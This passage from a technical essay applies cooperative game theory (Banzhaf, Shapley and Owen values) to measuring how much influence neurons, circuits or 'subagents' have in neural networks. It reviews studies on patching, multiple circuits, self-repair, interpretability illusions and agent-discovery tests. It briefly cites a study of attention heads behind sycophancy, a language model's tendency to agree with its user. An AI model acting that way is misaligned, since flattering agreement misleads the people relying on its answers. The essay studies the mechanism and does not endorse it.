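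In the first study, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz ranked neurons in two layers by the effect of setting them to zero, then selected 12. Six had the largest measured effects, and the other six had the next largest estimated effects. Setting all 12 to zero lowered the margin between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

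Yet replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by 1% or less. The activations hardly varied between questions. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. The model needed the signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information specific to a question, such as which city is the capital of France.

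The neurons' effects were also almost perfectly additive, so zeroing any subset had an effect close to the sum of the separate effects. In an additive game, a component makes the same marginal contribution to every coalition, so its Banzhaf measure, Shapley value and leave-one-out effect are equal. The choice among these measures would therefore have changed almost nothing, but whether the neurons appeared to have any influence depended on whether their values were replaced with zero or with values from another question.

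The second study used questions that take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model first has to identify Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains of questions and kept those that each model could answer with a clear enough margin, which left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For each chain, he selected 12 neurons and copied in their activations from the first-step question, whose answer is the bridge.

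| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains where patching all 12 flips the preference to the bridge | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains where the generated answer then starts with the bridge | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Chains where 12 random neurons flip it | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips it, range over flipped chains | 1 to 6 neurons | 1 to 8 neurons | 1 to 7 neurons |
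| Flipped chains with separate subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Patching lowered the logit of the correct answer, Scar, and raised that of the bridge, Simba. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed around 85% to 92% of the margin. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the correct answer, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons represent only the bridge.

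The last row of the table means that two groups with no neuron in common could each flip the preference on their own. This happened more often when the model was unsure: among flipped chains, such groups existed in 13 of 15 with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this is only suggestive. But we would expect this pattern if each neuron lowers the margin by a fairly fixed amount, because a few neurons could then overcome a small margin, leaving enough others to flip the preference too.

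The groups were closely tied to their own questions. The ranking of subsets barely changed when Yavuz rephrased a question. Patching a group's neurons removed more than the entire margin on its own chain, but typically only 9% to 18% of the margin on other chains.

Yavuz doesn't report Banzhaf or Shapley scores, although his 4,096 measurements per group would be enough to calculate them exactly. These scores would apply only to a game among the 12 neurons in which every other neuron works normally, and wouldn't equal the same neurons' scores in a game that includes the whole network.

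The study has one author and covers models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, with at most 11 chains per model. He chose neurons mostly for their individual effects, so he may have missed neurons that matter only in combination. He intervened only at the last word of the prompt and drew only one random group for each question. He identified the separate subsets from the margin and didn't check that each one changed the generated answer. The replacement result in the first study still seems a good reason to compare zeroing a component with substituting values from similar inputs before crediting it with influence over a particular answer.

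### Scores for pairs

A single number for each component can't show whether two components back each other up or need each other. The joint effect of i and j, when the members of T are also working, is

v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is the change in i's marginal contribution when j joins. It is 0 if i and j act independently, positive if each makes the other more useful, and negative if they overlap or interfere. In the party example, with A already saying yes, the joint effect of B and C is 4 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 hour. Under an exclusive-or rule, where each subagent scores 0, the joint effect is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

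The sign reverses when one measures effects by removing components from a complete network. Removing two backups such as B and C together has a larger effect than the sum of the separate removals. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied attention heads involved in sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user. It reports that removing six of the heads together has a far smaller effect than the separate removals would suggest, with a ratio of about 0.2. It describes some of the heads as substitutes, but substitutes should show the opposite pattern. A small joint effect is more typical of parts that are all needed for the same result, since removing any one of them already produces most of the effect.

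The joint effect of a pair depends on which other components are working, so a score for the pair again needs an average over the possible sets T of working components. The Banzhaf interaction index weights every T equally, while the Shapley interaction index uses weights based on random orders in which the pair joins as a unit. The Shapley interaction index has the drawback that the individual scores already add up to the whole of v, and the pair scores are added to that total.

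Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, restore a fixed total. When the index covers individuals and pairs, an individual gets only what it achieves alone. A pair gets its joint effect at the point in a random order just before the first of the two joins. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, instead choose the scores whose sums best predict v for every coalition, while matching the empty and full coalitions exactly. The three methods give these scores for the length of the stay at the party, in hours:

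| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor index | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2⅙ | 0 | ⅙ |
| B | ⅔ | 0 | ⅙ |
| C | 1⅙ | 0 | ⅙ |
| A and B | 1½ | 1⅔ | 1½ |
| A and C | 2½ | 2⅔ | 2½ |
| B and C | −½ | −⅓ | −½ |
| Sum | 7½ | 4 | 4 |

Once pairs have scores of their own, several indices satisfy the natural extensions of Shapley's axioms of linearity, symmetry, null player and efficiency. Each method therefore needs a further condition to single it out, or gives up efficiency. Faith-Shap seems the most useful of the three for predicting what will happen when someone removes a group. Adding up its scores predicts the stay for every coalition to within ⅙ of an hour. Adding up the ordinary Shapley values predicts that A alone would stay 2⅙ hours, but the true answer is zero.

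Kaufman and colleagues took another route in a study of five yeast genes that help repair damage from ultraviolet light. They wrote v as a weighted sum of unanimity games and kept only the largest terms. In this simplified game, removing the gene *RAD18* leaves no repair at all, because every remaining term includes it. This is not apparent from its Shapley value of about 0.43. The terms also show that two other genes still contribute when a third, *REV3*, is missing, which led the researchers to suggest that the cell has another repair enzyme.

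Interaction scores also depend on which outcome is measured. In Yavuz's second study, at most 11 of 660 pairs of neurons in any model had a joint effect on the margin above his threshold. But neurons that affect the margin independently can still interact strongly in their effect on the choice. The three neurons that each add 2 to the margin have no joint effects on it, yet any one of them is enough to change the choice when the rest of the network contributes −1, and all three are required when it contributes −5.

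The number of pairs grows from 66 for 12 neurons to 32,640 for Mixtral's experts and about 148 million for Inception-v3's filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduce the work by calculating interactions only among the inputs with the highest individual scores. Inside a network, the same shortcut would miss two components that work like an exclusive-or, since each can have an individual score of 0.

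## Can a network's internals settle how much influence each part has?

Researchers can read every weight and activation in a trained network, but that doesn't answer every question about influence. Suppose they have only recordings of past activations, in which two neurons, h1 and h2, always had the same value as each other and as the network's output. The network could be outputting h1, in which case h2 has no influence, or the average of the two, in which case they have equal influence. More recordings like these can't distinguish the two rules, which give different outputs only when h1 and h2 differ.

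A researcher who has the weights can set h1 to 1 and h2 to 0, run the rest of the network and read the output. Because a network is a computer program, we can calculate the effect of any precisely stated intervention. Such an effect is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated assumptions allow only one answer. The values of v come from these interventions, so once we have chosen v, the Banzhaf measure and the Shapley value are identifiable too. Any remaining uncertainty comes from sampling coalitions instead of measuring them all.

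Identifying which higher-level variables a network implements is harder. To measure how much influence a "cautious" subagent has, we first need to know which pattern of activity counts as its verdict, and several incompatible answers can pass the same tests.

### The same network in different variables

Suppose we can see from the weights that the output is (h1 + h2)/2, where h1 and h2 are the activations of two neurons. If we raise either activation by 1 and hold the other fixed, the output rises by 1/2, so each neuron has half the influence.

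We can also describe the same two neurons by u = (h1 + h2)/2 and w = (h1 − h2)/2. This loses no information, because h1 = u + w and h2 = u − w. The output is then u. Raising u by 1 raises the output by 1, and changing w doesn't affect it, so u has all the influence.

Both descriptions are correct, but changing one variable while holding the other fixed means something different in each. Raising u by 1 with w fixed raises both neurons by 1, while raising h1 by 1 with h2 fixed raises both u and w by 1/2.

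Even the influence of h1 depends on the variable we pair it with. If we describe the network by h1 and w, the output is h1 − w. Raising h1 by 1 then raises the output by 1, twice as much as before, because keeping w fixed means raising h2 too.

| Variables | Output | Effect of raising each variable by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | (h1 + h2)/2 | ½ and ½ |
| u and w | u | 1 and 0 |
| h1 and w | h1 − w | 1 and −1 |

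The influence of the pair as a whole doesn't have this problem. Setting both h1 and h2 fixes the output, and so does setting both u and w. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study the general case in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They divide a network's variables into blocks that each encode one concept, and ask which new descriptions preserve the blocks' causal meaning. Any reversible change within a block preserves it, as long as researchers keep track of which variables belong to which concept.

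Mixing blocks can destroy that meaning. Suppose x1 and x2 are separate variables, each either 0 or 1. We replace them with y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. The intervention "set x1 to 0" then becomes "copy y2 into y1", which no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every such mixture breaks at least one possible account of what the blocks mean, though it may preserve others. Their theorem takes the blocks as given, so we can't use it to determine where one subagent ends and another begins.

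### What could make one description privileged?

One reason to prefer neurons is that many networks have a step that processes each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative values with zero. If h1 is 1 and h2 is −1, this step changes only h2, but it changes both u (from 0 to 1/2) and w (from 1 to 1/2). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also mentions evidence that unusually large activations line up with individual neurons. But single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for concepts in directions that combine multiple neurons, as u does.

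Another approach is to choose variables that vary independently. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into groups that carry as little information about each other as possible. If h1 and h2 are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, this criterion favors them over u and w, which are dependent. For example, if u is 1/2, the neurons differ, so w can't be 0. But if h1 and h2 follow independent normal distributions with the same variance, u and w are independent too, and the criterion doesn't favor either pair.

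We could also prefer the simplest description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a case in which two research teams explained the same model's behaviour on the same task by inconsistent mechanisms. They recommend explanations that are simple, predict new observations, and are hard to adjust to fit contrary evidence. They admit that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. The ranking also depends on how much we want to explain. Describing the output as u looks simpler than describing it as (h1 + h2)/2, but if the network has a second output equal to h1, that second output is simpler to describe in terms of neurons.

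The choice of which descriptions to allow could also depend on what people are able to change. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links this choice to which operations on a system may count as evidence that it implements something. What people can change seems a good guide for an engineer who plans to edit particular neurons. It is less helpful for deciding whether a network really contains a subagent, because what the network contains doesn't depend on the editing tools available.

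### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. The researchers trained a network to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs. It had only two layers of three neurons each between input and output, so they could search it thoroughly.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that matched its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average, not counting trivial variants such as swapping the labels 0 and 1.

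They also started with two algorithms for exclusive-or and searched for neurons whose activity could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Not counting redundant ones, 159 mappings from steps to neurons passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

The choice of algorithm can change which part seems responsible for a decision. One way to compute exclusive-or is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. If both inputs are 1, the output is 0. In the first algorithm, the step that detects two 1s vetoes the output, and reversing that step alone would change the result. In the second, neither check succeeds, and reversing either one would change the result. Someone investigating what stopped an action would therefore find a veto only in the first algorithm.

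As layer size increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No trained network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

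The number of explanations for a network's behaviour fell as the number of logic gates it learned at once rose from one to four, then showed no clear change. Language models learn a great many tasks, which could make them less ambiguous, but they also have far more neurons, which could have the opposite effect. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

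Influence is still well defined when a network has many circuits. If v is 1 when the parts left running compute the right answer, each perfect circuit is a winning coalition. In the party example, {A, B} and {A, C} both win. The Banzhaf measure and the Shapley value each give one answer because they take every coalition into account. Finding one circuit doesn't show that everything outside it has no influence, just as finding that {A, B} wins doesn't show that C has none.

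Multiple interpretations are a more serious problem, because we can't score a subagent until we know which neurons represent it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several may be acceptable if explanations only have to help people predict and control the network. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply works if we want to know what a specific intervention will do, because every correct explanation must predict the same result. But two explanations can predict the same behaviour and still imply that different subagents are to blame for it, so the reply doesn't help us assign blame.

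Preferring explanations with the fewest parts never narrowed the list to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that tiny networks trained on logic gates differ greatly from language models.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network's activity, and changing that activity must have the same effect as changing the variable in the algorithm.

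Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, in which they replace the relevant activity with activity from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, suppose Juana and Kristi find a mango, and a language model has to complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". One possible algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second and then picks the other person. If we copy that record from a sentence in which the giver was named first, the algorithm predicts that the model will answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true.

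The record may not correspond to any single neuron, so researchers first translate the activations into new variables, as when we replaced h1 and h2 with u and w. They usually train this translation, called an alignment map, to make the test succeed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions we can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it. Roughly speaking, the map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and return activations that produce that result. Because the map can do the algorithm's computation itself, we learn little about the network from the test.

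Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Using complicated maps, they matched the algorithm for sentences like the one about the mango to language models with random weights, with 100% accuracy. They also matched it to small trained models that had never learned the task.

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones, which only add up activations with fixed weights. With linear maps, the match came close to perfect only in fully trained models. In 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small recurrent networks do. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

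Testing a map on new inputs helps too. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on names it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. A map that works only on names from its training has probably memorised them, so this seems a sensible minimum test for any claim about where a subagent's verdict is stored.

### Several circuits for one task

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for circuits that differ from those they have already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, an early language model, and the task of working out who receives an object. They penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits, and tested each circuit with all connections outside it set to zero.

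Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, both got every answer right. They shared only 96 connections. That is about twice the 46 or so that two random selections of the same sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance.

Across 20 searches, the circuits had only 11 connections in common. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none, and an 11-connection core obtained by intersecting circuits got over 90% of answers right on its own. The circuits therefore seem to share something important, even though most of their connections differ. Chen and colleagues instead take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

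The search then narrowed the core down to three connections, which got 86.7% of answers right by themselves. With the rest of the model running normally, the three had an unusual effect:

| Core connections still working | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 100% |
| Any two | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any one | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| None | 31.2% |

Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that no single connection is indispensable, but the results in the table are almost the same as for majority rule among three voters. Each connection has a leave-one-out effect of at most 0.2 percentage points, yet a Shapley value of about 23 points and a Banzhaf measure of about 34 points. The pattern is surprising because the three connections form a single path from input to output, and cutting a path once should do as much damage as cutting it twice. The result needs replication before anybody builds on it.

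When Chen and colleagues removed all three connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. New searches that excluded these connections found no circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names, they found accurate circuits for each type that used none of the three connections. So whether a part seems necessary can depend on which inputs we group together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that averaging over different examples can blend several mechanisms into one circuit.

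The number of acceptable circuits also falls when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour, as it did in the networks trained on several logic gates. With a different search method, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections when they only had to favour the right answer, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

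Conversely, different tasks can have the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks. In the Gemma-2 models, under one search method, any two tasks' circuits shared between 62% and 100% of their combined components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who receives an object were identical. Finding a component in a task's circuit is therefore weak evidence that the component specialises in that task.

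Even if we can't agree on how a network works, we may still be able to tell whether two networks work the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each network by altering parts that don't seem necessary for its task. If two networks share a mechanism, a linear map should translate a variant's activations into the other network's about as well as into those of the network it came from. They score the similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

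They tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. When the task was to work out who receives an object, the average was 0.73 or 0.92 for models from the same family and 0.13 for models from different families. This suggests that researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family. But anyone using the method has to assume that some parts are irrelevant, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that parts outside one circuit may belong to another.

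### When the network repairs itself

Removing a component can change what the others do. In GPT-2, a few attention heads copy the right name into the answer. Backup heads do little until researchers remove those heads, and then they take over the copying. Other models show similar compensation, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect.

Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin between the right and wrong answers. Its backup normally adds nothing, but adds 1.5 when the head is missing. Removing the head therefore lowers the margin by only 0.5. If we also hold the backup at its usual value of zero, the margin falls by 2. Both numbers are correct, but the first is the effect of removing the head and the second is the head's contribution in normal use. The backup has a leave-one-out effect of 0. The Shapley value gives 1.25 to the head and 0.75 to the backup, because it also counts what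 the backup adds when the head is missing.

Chen and colleagues say that their circuits differ from backups because all of them are active in normal operation. Their main test doesn't show this, because they ran each circuit with every other connection set to zero, and a backup might take over under those conditions. The test can identify many circuits that are able to do a job, but not how many were doing it before the researchers intervened.

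### Activations the network never produces

Interventions can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose h1 and h2 both always equal u, and the output is (h1 + h2)/2 + 10(h1 − h2). The second term is normally zero, so it wouldn't show up in recordings. But if we raise h1 alone by 1, the output rises by 10.5, and if we raise h2 alone by 1, the output falls by 9.5. These are the true effects of the interventions, but we learn almost nothing from them about how the network normally works, because in normal use only u varies, and raising u by 1 raises the output by 1.

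Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can create an illusion of this kind. One direction in a network's activity may distinguish two types of input without affecting the output. Another may be dormant, meaning it would affect the output if it varied, but it normally doesn't. Patching along a diagonal between the two uses the difference in the first direction to activate the second, so the researcher seems to have found a variable that controls the output. To reduce the risk, Makelov and colleagues recommended patching at bottlenecks, such as the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its result.

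Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that a genuine variable may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions isn't always a mistake. They also pointed out that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network. They are right about control, but controlling an output through a variable doesn't show that the variable normally influences it.

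In the newest work, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) find the same kind of illusion without dormant directions. They tried to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't agree with gender. A simple example shows how this can work. Let g record gender, with −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The verb depends only on n, and is plural when n is above zero. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1/2.

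We can also describe the same state by u = (g + n)/2 and w = (g − n)/2. In a sentence about a man, u is −3/4 and w is −1/4. In a sentence about a woman, u is 1/4. If we copy that value of u into the sentence about the man and keep his w, then n becomes u − w = 1/2 and the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because u mixes two unrelated variables, g and n.

Such a variable appeared in a language model with a billion parameters when the experiments used linear maps only slightly more flexible than the usual ones. Another appeared in a task that researchers had taken seriously, in which a larger model adds two-digit numbers. This variable seemed to record whether to carry a 1, and changing it changed the tens digit as predicted. But removing the two directions that contained it lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The paper acknowledges that self-repair could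 explain such a small drop, so the result is strong evidence against the variable but not conclusive.

A better check is to look at the variable's values on ordinary inputs. When a variable is genuine, inputs that normally lead to a plural verb already have values that produce plural verbs. In the false case, sentences about men and sentences about women both have values that produce singular verbs, and only the intervention changes this. Checking whether the altered activations look unusual may not be enough, because the network might produce very similar ones for other inputs. In the example, n = 1/2 could be normal for a sentence with a plural subject.

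### When is an influence figure identifiable?

If we have a network's weights and can intervene freely, each part has a unique influence figure once we have made a few choices. We define v, as before, by choosing the parts, the outcome, the inputs and the replacement values. We also choose which other variables stay fixed when a part changes and which may respond, and how to combine the results, for example by the Banzhaf measure or the Shapley value. Yavuz's study of 12 neurons makes all of these choices except how to combine the results.

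We need stronger assumptions to measure influence from recordings alone. The recordings must cover the relevant combinations of states, and nothing unrecorded can affect both the parts and the outcome. If h1 and h2 never differ in the recordings, we can't tell whether the output is h1 or the average of the two. If we already know it is either h1 or the average, a single run with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0 shows which.

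To measure the influence of a subagent that exists only as a pattern across many neurons, we also have to make an assumption about how networks store such patterns, for example that they store them linearly. Testing on new inputs and checking where ordinary activations lie can rule out some false patterns, but neither guarantees that only one will remain. Two researchers who study the same weights but make different assumptions about how a subagent's verdict is stored could therefore report different amounts of influence, even if both calculate correctly.

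## Does the answer depend on how the agent is divided into subagents?

A researcher who can't tell B and C apart might treat them as a single subagent, BC, which says yes or no as a whole. The agent then acts only if A and BC both say yes, and the scores change:

| | Banzhaf measure, B and C separate | Banzhaf measure, B and C merged | Shapley–Shubik index, B and C separate | Shapley–Shubik index, B and C merged |
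|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| B and C in total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The merger leaves the pair's total Banzhaf measure at 1/2 but raises the pair's share of the credit from 1/3 to 1/2. A's scores on both measures fall, although A's role has not changed.

### Why merging two members preserves their Banzhaf total

The Banzhaf result holds for any two members, i and j, of any game. Let S be a coalition that contains neither. When the merged pair joins S, it contributes v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S). We can split this contribution into two steps by adding i first and then j, or j first and then i. Averaging the two routes gives

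½ × [i's contribution to S + i's contribution to S ∪ {j} + j's contribution to S + j's contribution to S ∪ {i}]

The Banzhaf measure weights all four contributions equally. If we average this expression over every S, we therefore get i's Banzhaf measure plus j's.

The Shapley value gives S and S ∪ {j} different weights because they differ in size. In the example, B and C each contribute 1 only when they join {A}, which has a weight of 1/6, so their values add up to 1/3. After they merge, BC contributes 1 when it joins {A}, which now has a weight of 1/2, so its value is 1/2.

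Merging two subagents doesn't always raise their combined Shapley share. If all three subagents must agree, or if any one of them is enough, merging B and C lowers their share from 2/3 to 1/2. In general, merging two members that overlap raises their share if the overlap occurs when more than half of the other members have joined, and lowers it if the overlap occurs when fewer than half have. The reverse holds for members that need each other. If two members never affect each other's contributions, merging them changes neither measure, so the grouping would hardly matter for the 12 neurons whose effects Yavuz found to be almost additive.

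Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, based a new characterisation on this property of pairs, now known as 2-efficiency. The characterisation keeps three of Dubey and Shapley's four axioms and replaces the artificial one about the total number of pivotal positions. Casajus (2012), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, showed that symmetry isn't needed either. If the axioms cover games with different numbers of players, 2-efficiency needs only the further axiom that a member who always contributes the same amount must score that amount.

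But 2-efficiency doesn't make the Banzhaf measure independent of the grouping. It applies to a single merger of two members, which can change the other members' scores. When three subagents must all agree, merging two of them gives the pair a Banzhaf measure of 1/2, as 2-efficiency requires, and raises the third's from 1/4 to 1/2. This is why a bloc of all three scores more than its members' separate scores combined.

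### Splitting one subagent into many

Now suppose a closer look shows that A consists of several checks, such as whether the evening is free and whether there is a bus home, and says yes only if every check passes.

| Checks inside A | Total Shapley–Shubik index of the checks | Total Banzhaf measure of the checks | Banzhaf measure of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
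| 10 | 65/66 | about 0.015 | 1/2,048 |

Dividing the person's cautious side into ten checks doesn't change which parties they go to, but that side now has nearly all the credit by the Shapley–Shubik index and almost no influence by the Banzhaf measure.

Dividing the agent differently changes the Banzhaf measure because the coin-flip assumption then applies to different units. Ten separate coins all come up yes only once in 1,024 tries on average, so describing an agent as having ten checks that must all pass implies that it almost never acts. Merging B and C also changes the probability of a yes. If they flip separate coins, at least one comes up yes 3/4 of the time, but a single coin for BC comes up yes only half the time.

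We can avoid this by keeping the actual frequencies when we redraw the boundaries. Suppose B and C flip separate coins, and BC says yes when at least one of them does. BC then says yes 3/4 of the time, and A is pivotal with probability 3/4 whether we treat B and C as two subagents or one. The chance that A decides the outcome doesn't depend on how we group the other parts. This is another reason to record how a system's parts actually behave instead of assuming that each one flips a coin.

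The same remedy doesn't work for shares of credit. Suppose two equally important members each get half, and we then describe one of them as two equal members. We have to decide whether the three members now get a third each or the two original sides keep half each.

### Credit within a given grouping

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a way to keep the sides fixed. As Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe it, the groups first play a game among themselves, and each group then divides what it receives among its members. Both steps use the Shapley value. The result, called the Owen value, also equals a member's average marginal contribution over all orders of joining in which the members of each group arrive one after another.

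If B and C form a group, A can't come between them, which rules out the orders B, A, C and C, A, B. A is pivotal in both of those orders. Of the four that remain, A is pivotal in two, and B and C in one each, so A gets 1/2, and B and C get 1/4 each. Together, B and C get 1/2, the same as the merged subagent's score, but we can still see how much of it belongs to B.

Splitting A into ten checks no longer matters if we keep them in one group. The checks receive 1/2 between them, or 1/20 each, and B and C still get 1/4 each. But we have to know the groups before we start, and different groups give different answers:

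| Grouping | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| B with C | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A with B | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| A with C | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

C's credit ranges from 0 to 1/4 under the same decision rule. Subagents can also lose credit by being grouped together. When all three subagents must agree, B and C get 1/3 each on their own but only 1/4 each as a group, which game theorists call the joint-bargaining paradox.

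In politics, the groups are often obvious because parties have names and members. The parts of an agent have no such labels, so anyone who uses the Owen value needs some other reason to group B with C.

### Parts defined by their options

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames provide one formal definition of a subagent. A frame consists of the options open to an agent, the possible states of its environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each combination of option and state. *Cartesian Frames Definitions* gives several equivalent definitions of when one frame is a subagent of another. Roughly, the smaller agent's choice, together with whatever the rest of the larger agent does, must determine which option the larger agent takes.

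*Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes two special cases. A football player is a "multiplicative" subagent of the team, because each player controls part of what the team does. An agent that has made a commitment is an "additive" subagent of the same agent before the commitment, because it has fewer options. This second relation doesn't involve parts that vote. For example, someone who has promised to be home by midnight is an additive subagent of the person they were before promising.

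B is a multiplicative subagent of the party-goer. Its options are yes and no, and the votes of A and C are part of its environment. The pairs {B, C} and {A, B} also meet the definition. So would a fourth voter whose vote never counts, since the definition doesn't require a subagent's choice to make any difference. Similarly, we could divide a neural network into individual neurons or into sums and differences of their activations, provided we can set the variables independently.

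This permissiveness suits the framework's purpose, since the Alignment Newsletter presents Cartesian frames as a response to the lack of any sharp line between an agent and its environment. We can use the definitions to identify which parts could be treated as players in a game. But they refer only to options, environments and worlds, not preferences, so we can't use them to show that B wants food or that B and C belong together.

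### Would the part adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a causal test that counts a system as an agent if it would behave differently on learning that its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice can step left or right to get to some cheese, and it usually ends up where it meant to go. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, a mouse that had learned this would step away from the cheese to reach it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

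To apply the test to B, we could rewire the party-goer so that B's yes counts as a no, and let B find out. If B wants food, it should start saying no when there is food at the party, whereas if it is only a food detector, it will keep saying yes. Before the rewiring, the two versions of B vote identically and have the same effect on every decision, so every measure of influence over those decisions gives them the same score. We therefore can't tell from a part's influence whether it has preferences.

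This test is hard to run on a trained network. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy produced by reinforcement learning usually fails it, because the policy's weights no longer change after training. They count the policy together with its training process as an agent. A neuron's weights are also fixed after training. We might rewire the network and train it again, but training would probably adjust almost any neuron that affects performance, so nearly every part would pass. It might be more useful if we kept the weights fixed, described the changed effects in a language model's prompt, and checked whether the part's activity changes as its supposed goal requires.

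The test also gives a reason for grouping parts. If B and C both vote in order to get food, the procedure assigns both votes to the same agent, because it groups decisions that serve the same goal. We would then calculate the Owen value with B and C in one group. If C wants company instead, the procedure treats them as separate agents. Kenton and colleagues consider it a flaw that the procedure merges agents with a shared goal. In their example, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, and the procedure counts the robot and the human as one agent. If every part of a network served the training objective, the procedure would find only one agent in it.

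The number of agents also depends on which variables we include. A common design for reinforcement learning has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward for each action. Kenton and colleagues model them as two agents, where the actor tries to get a high rating from the critic and the critic tries to predict the reward accurately. If we leave out the variables that connect the two, the same system looks like one agent pursuing reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the more detailed one gives us two players to score.

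Leaving out an agent can be dangerous. The actor and critic together are trying to affect both the world and the reward, but if we model the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as part of the environment, the usual analysis implies that the system isn't trying to affect either.

### How well does a goal predict the part's behaviour?

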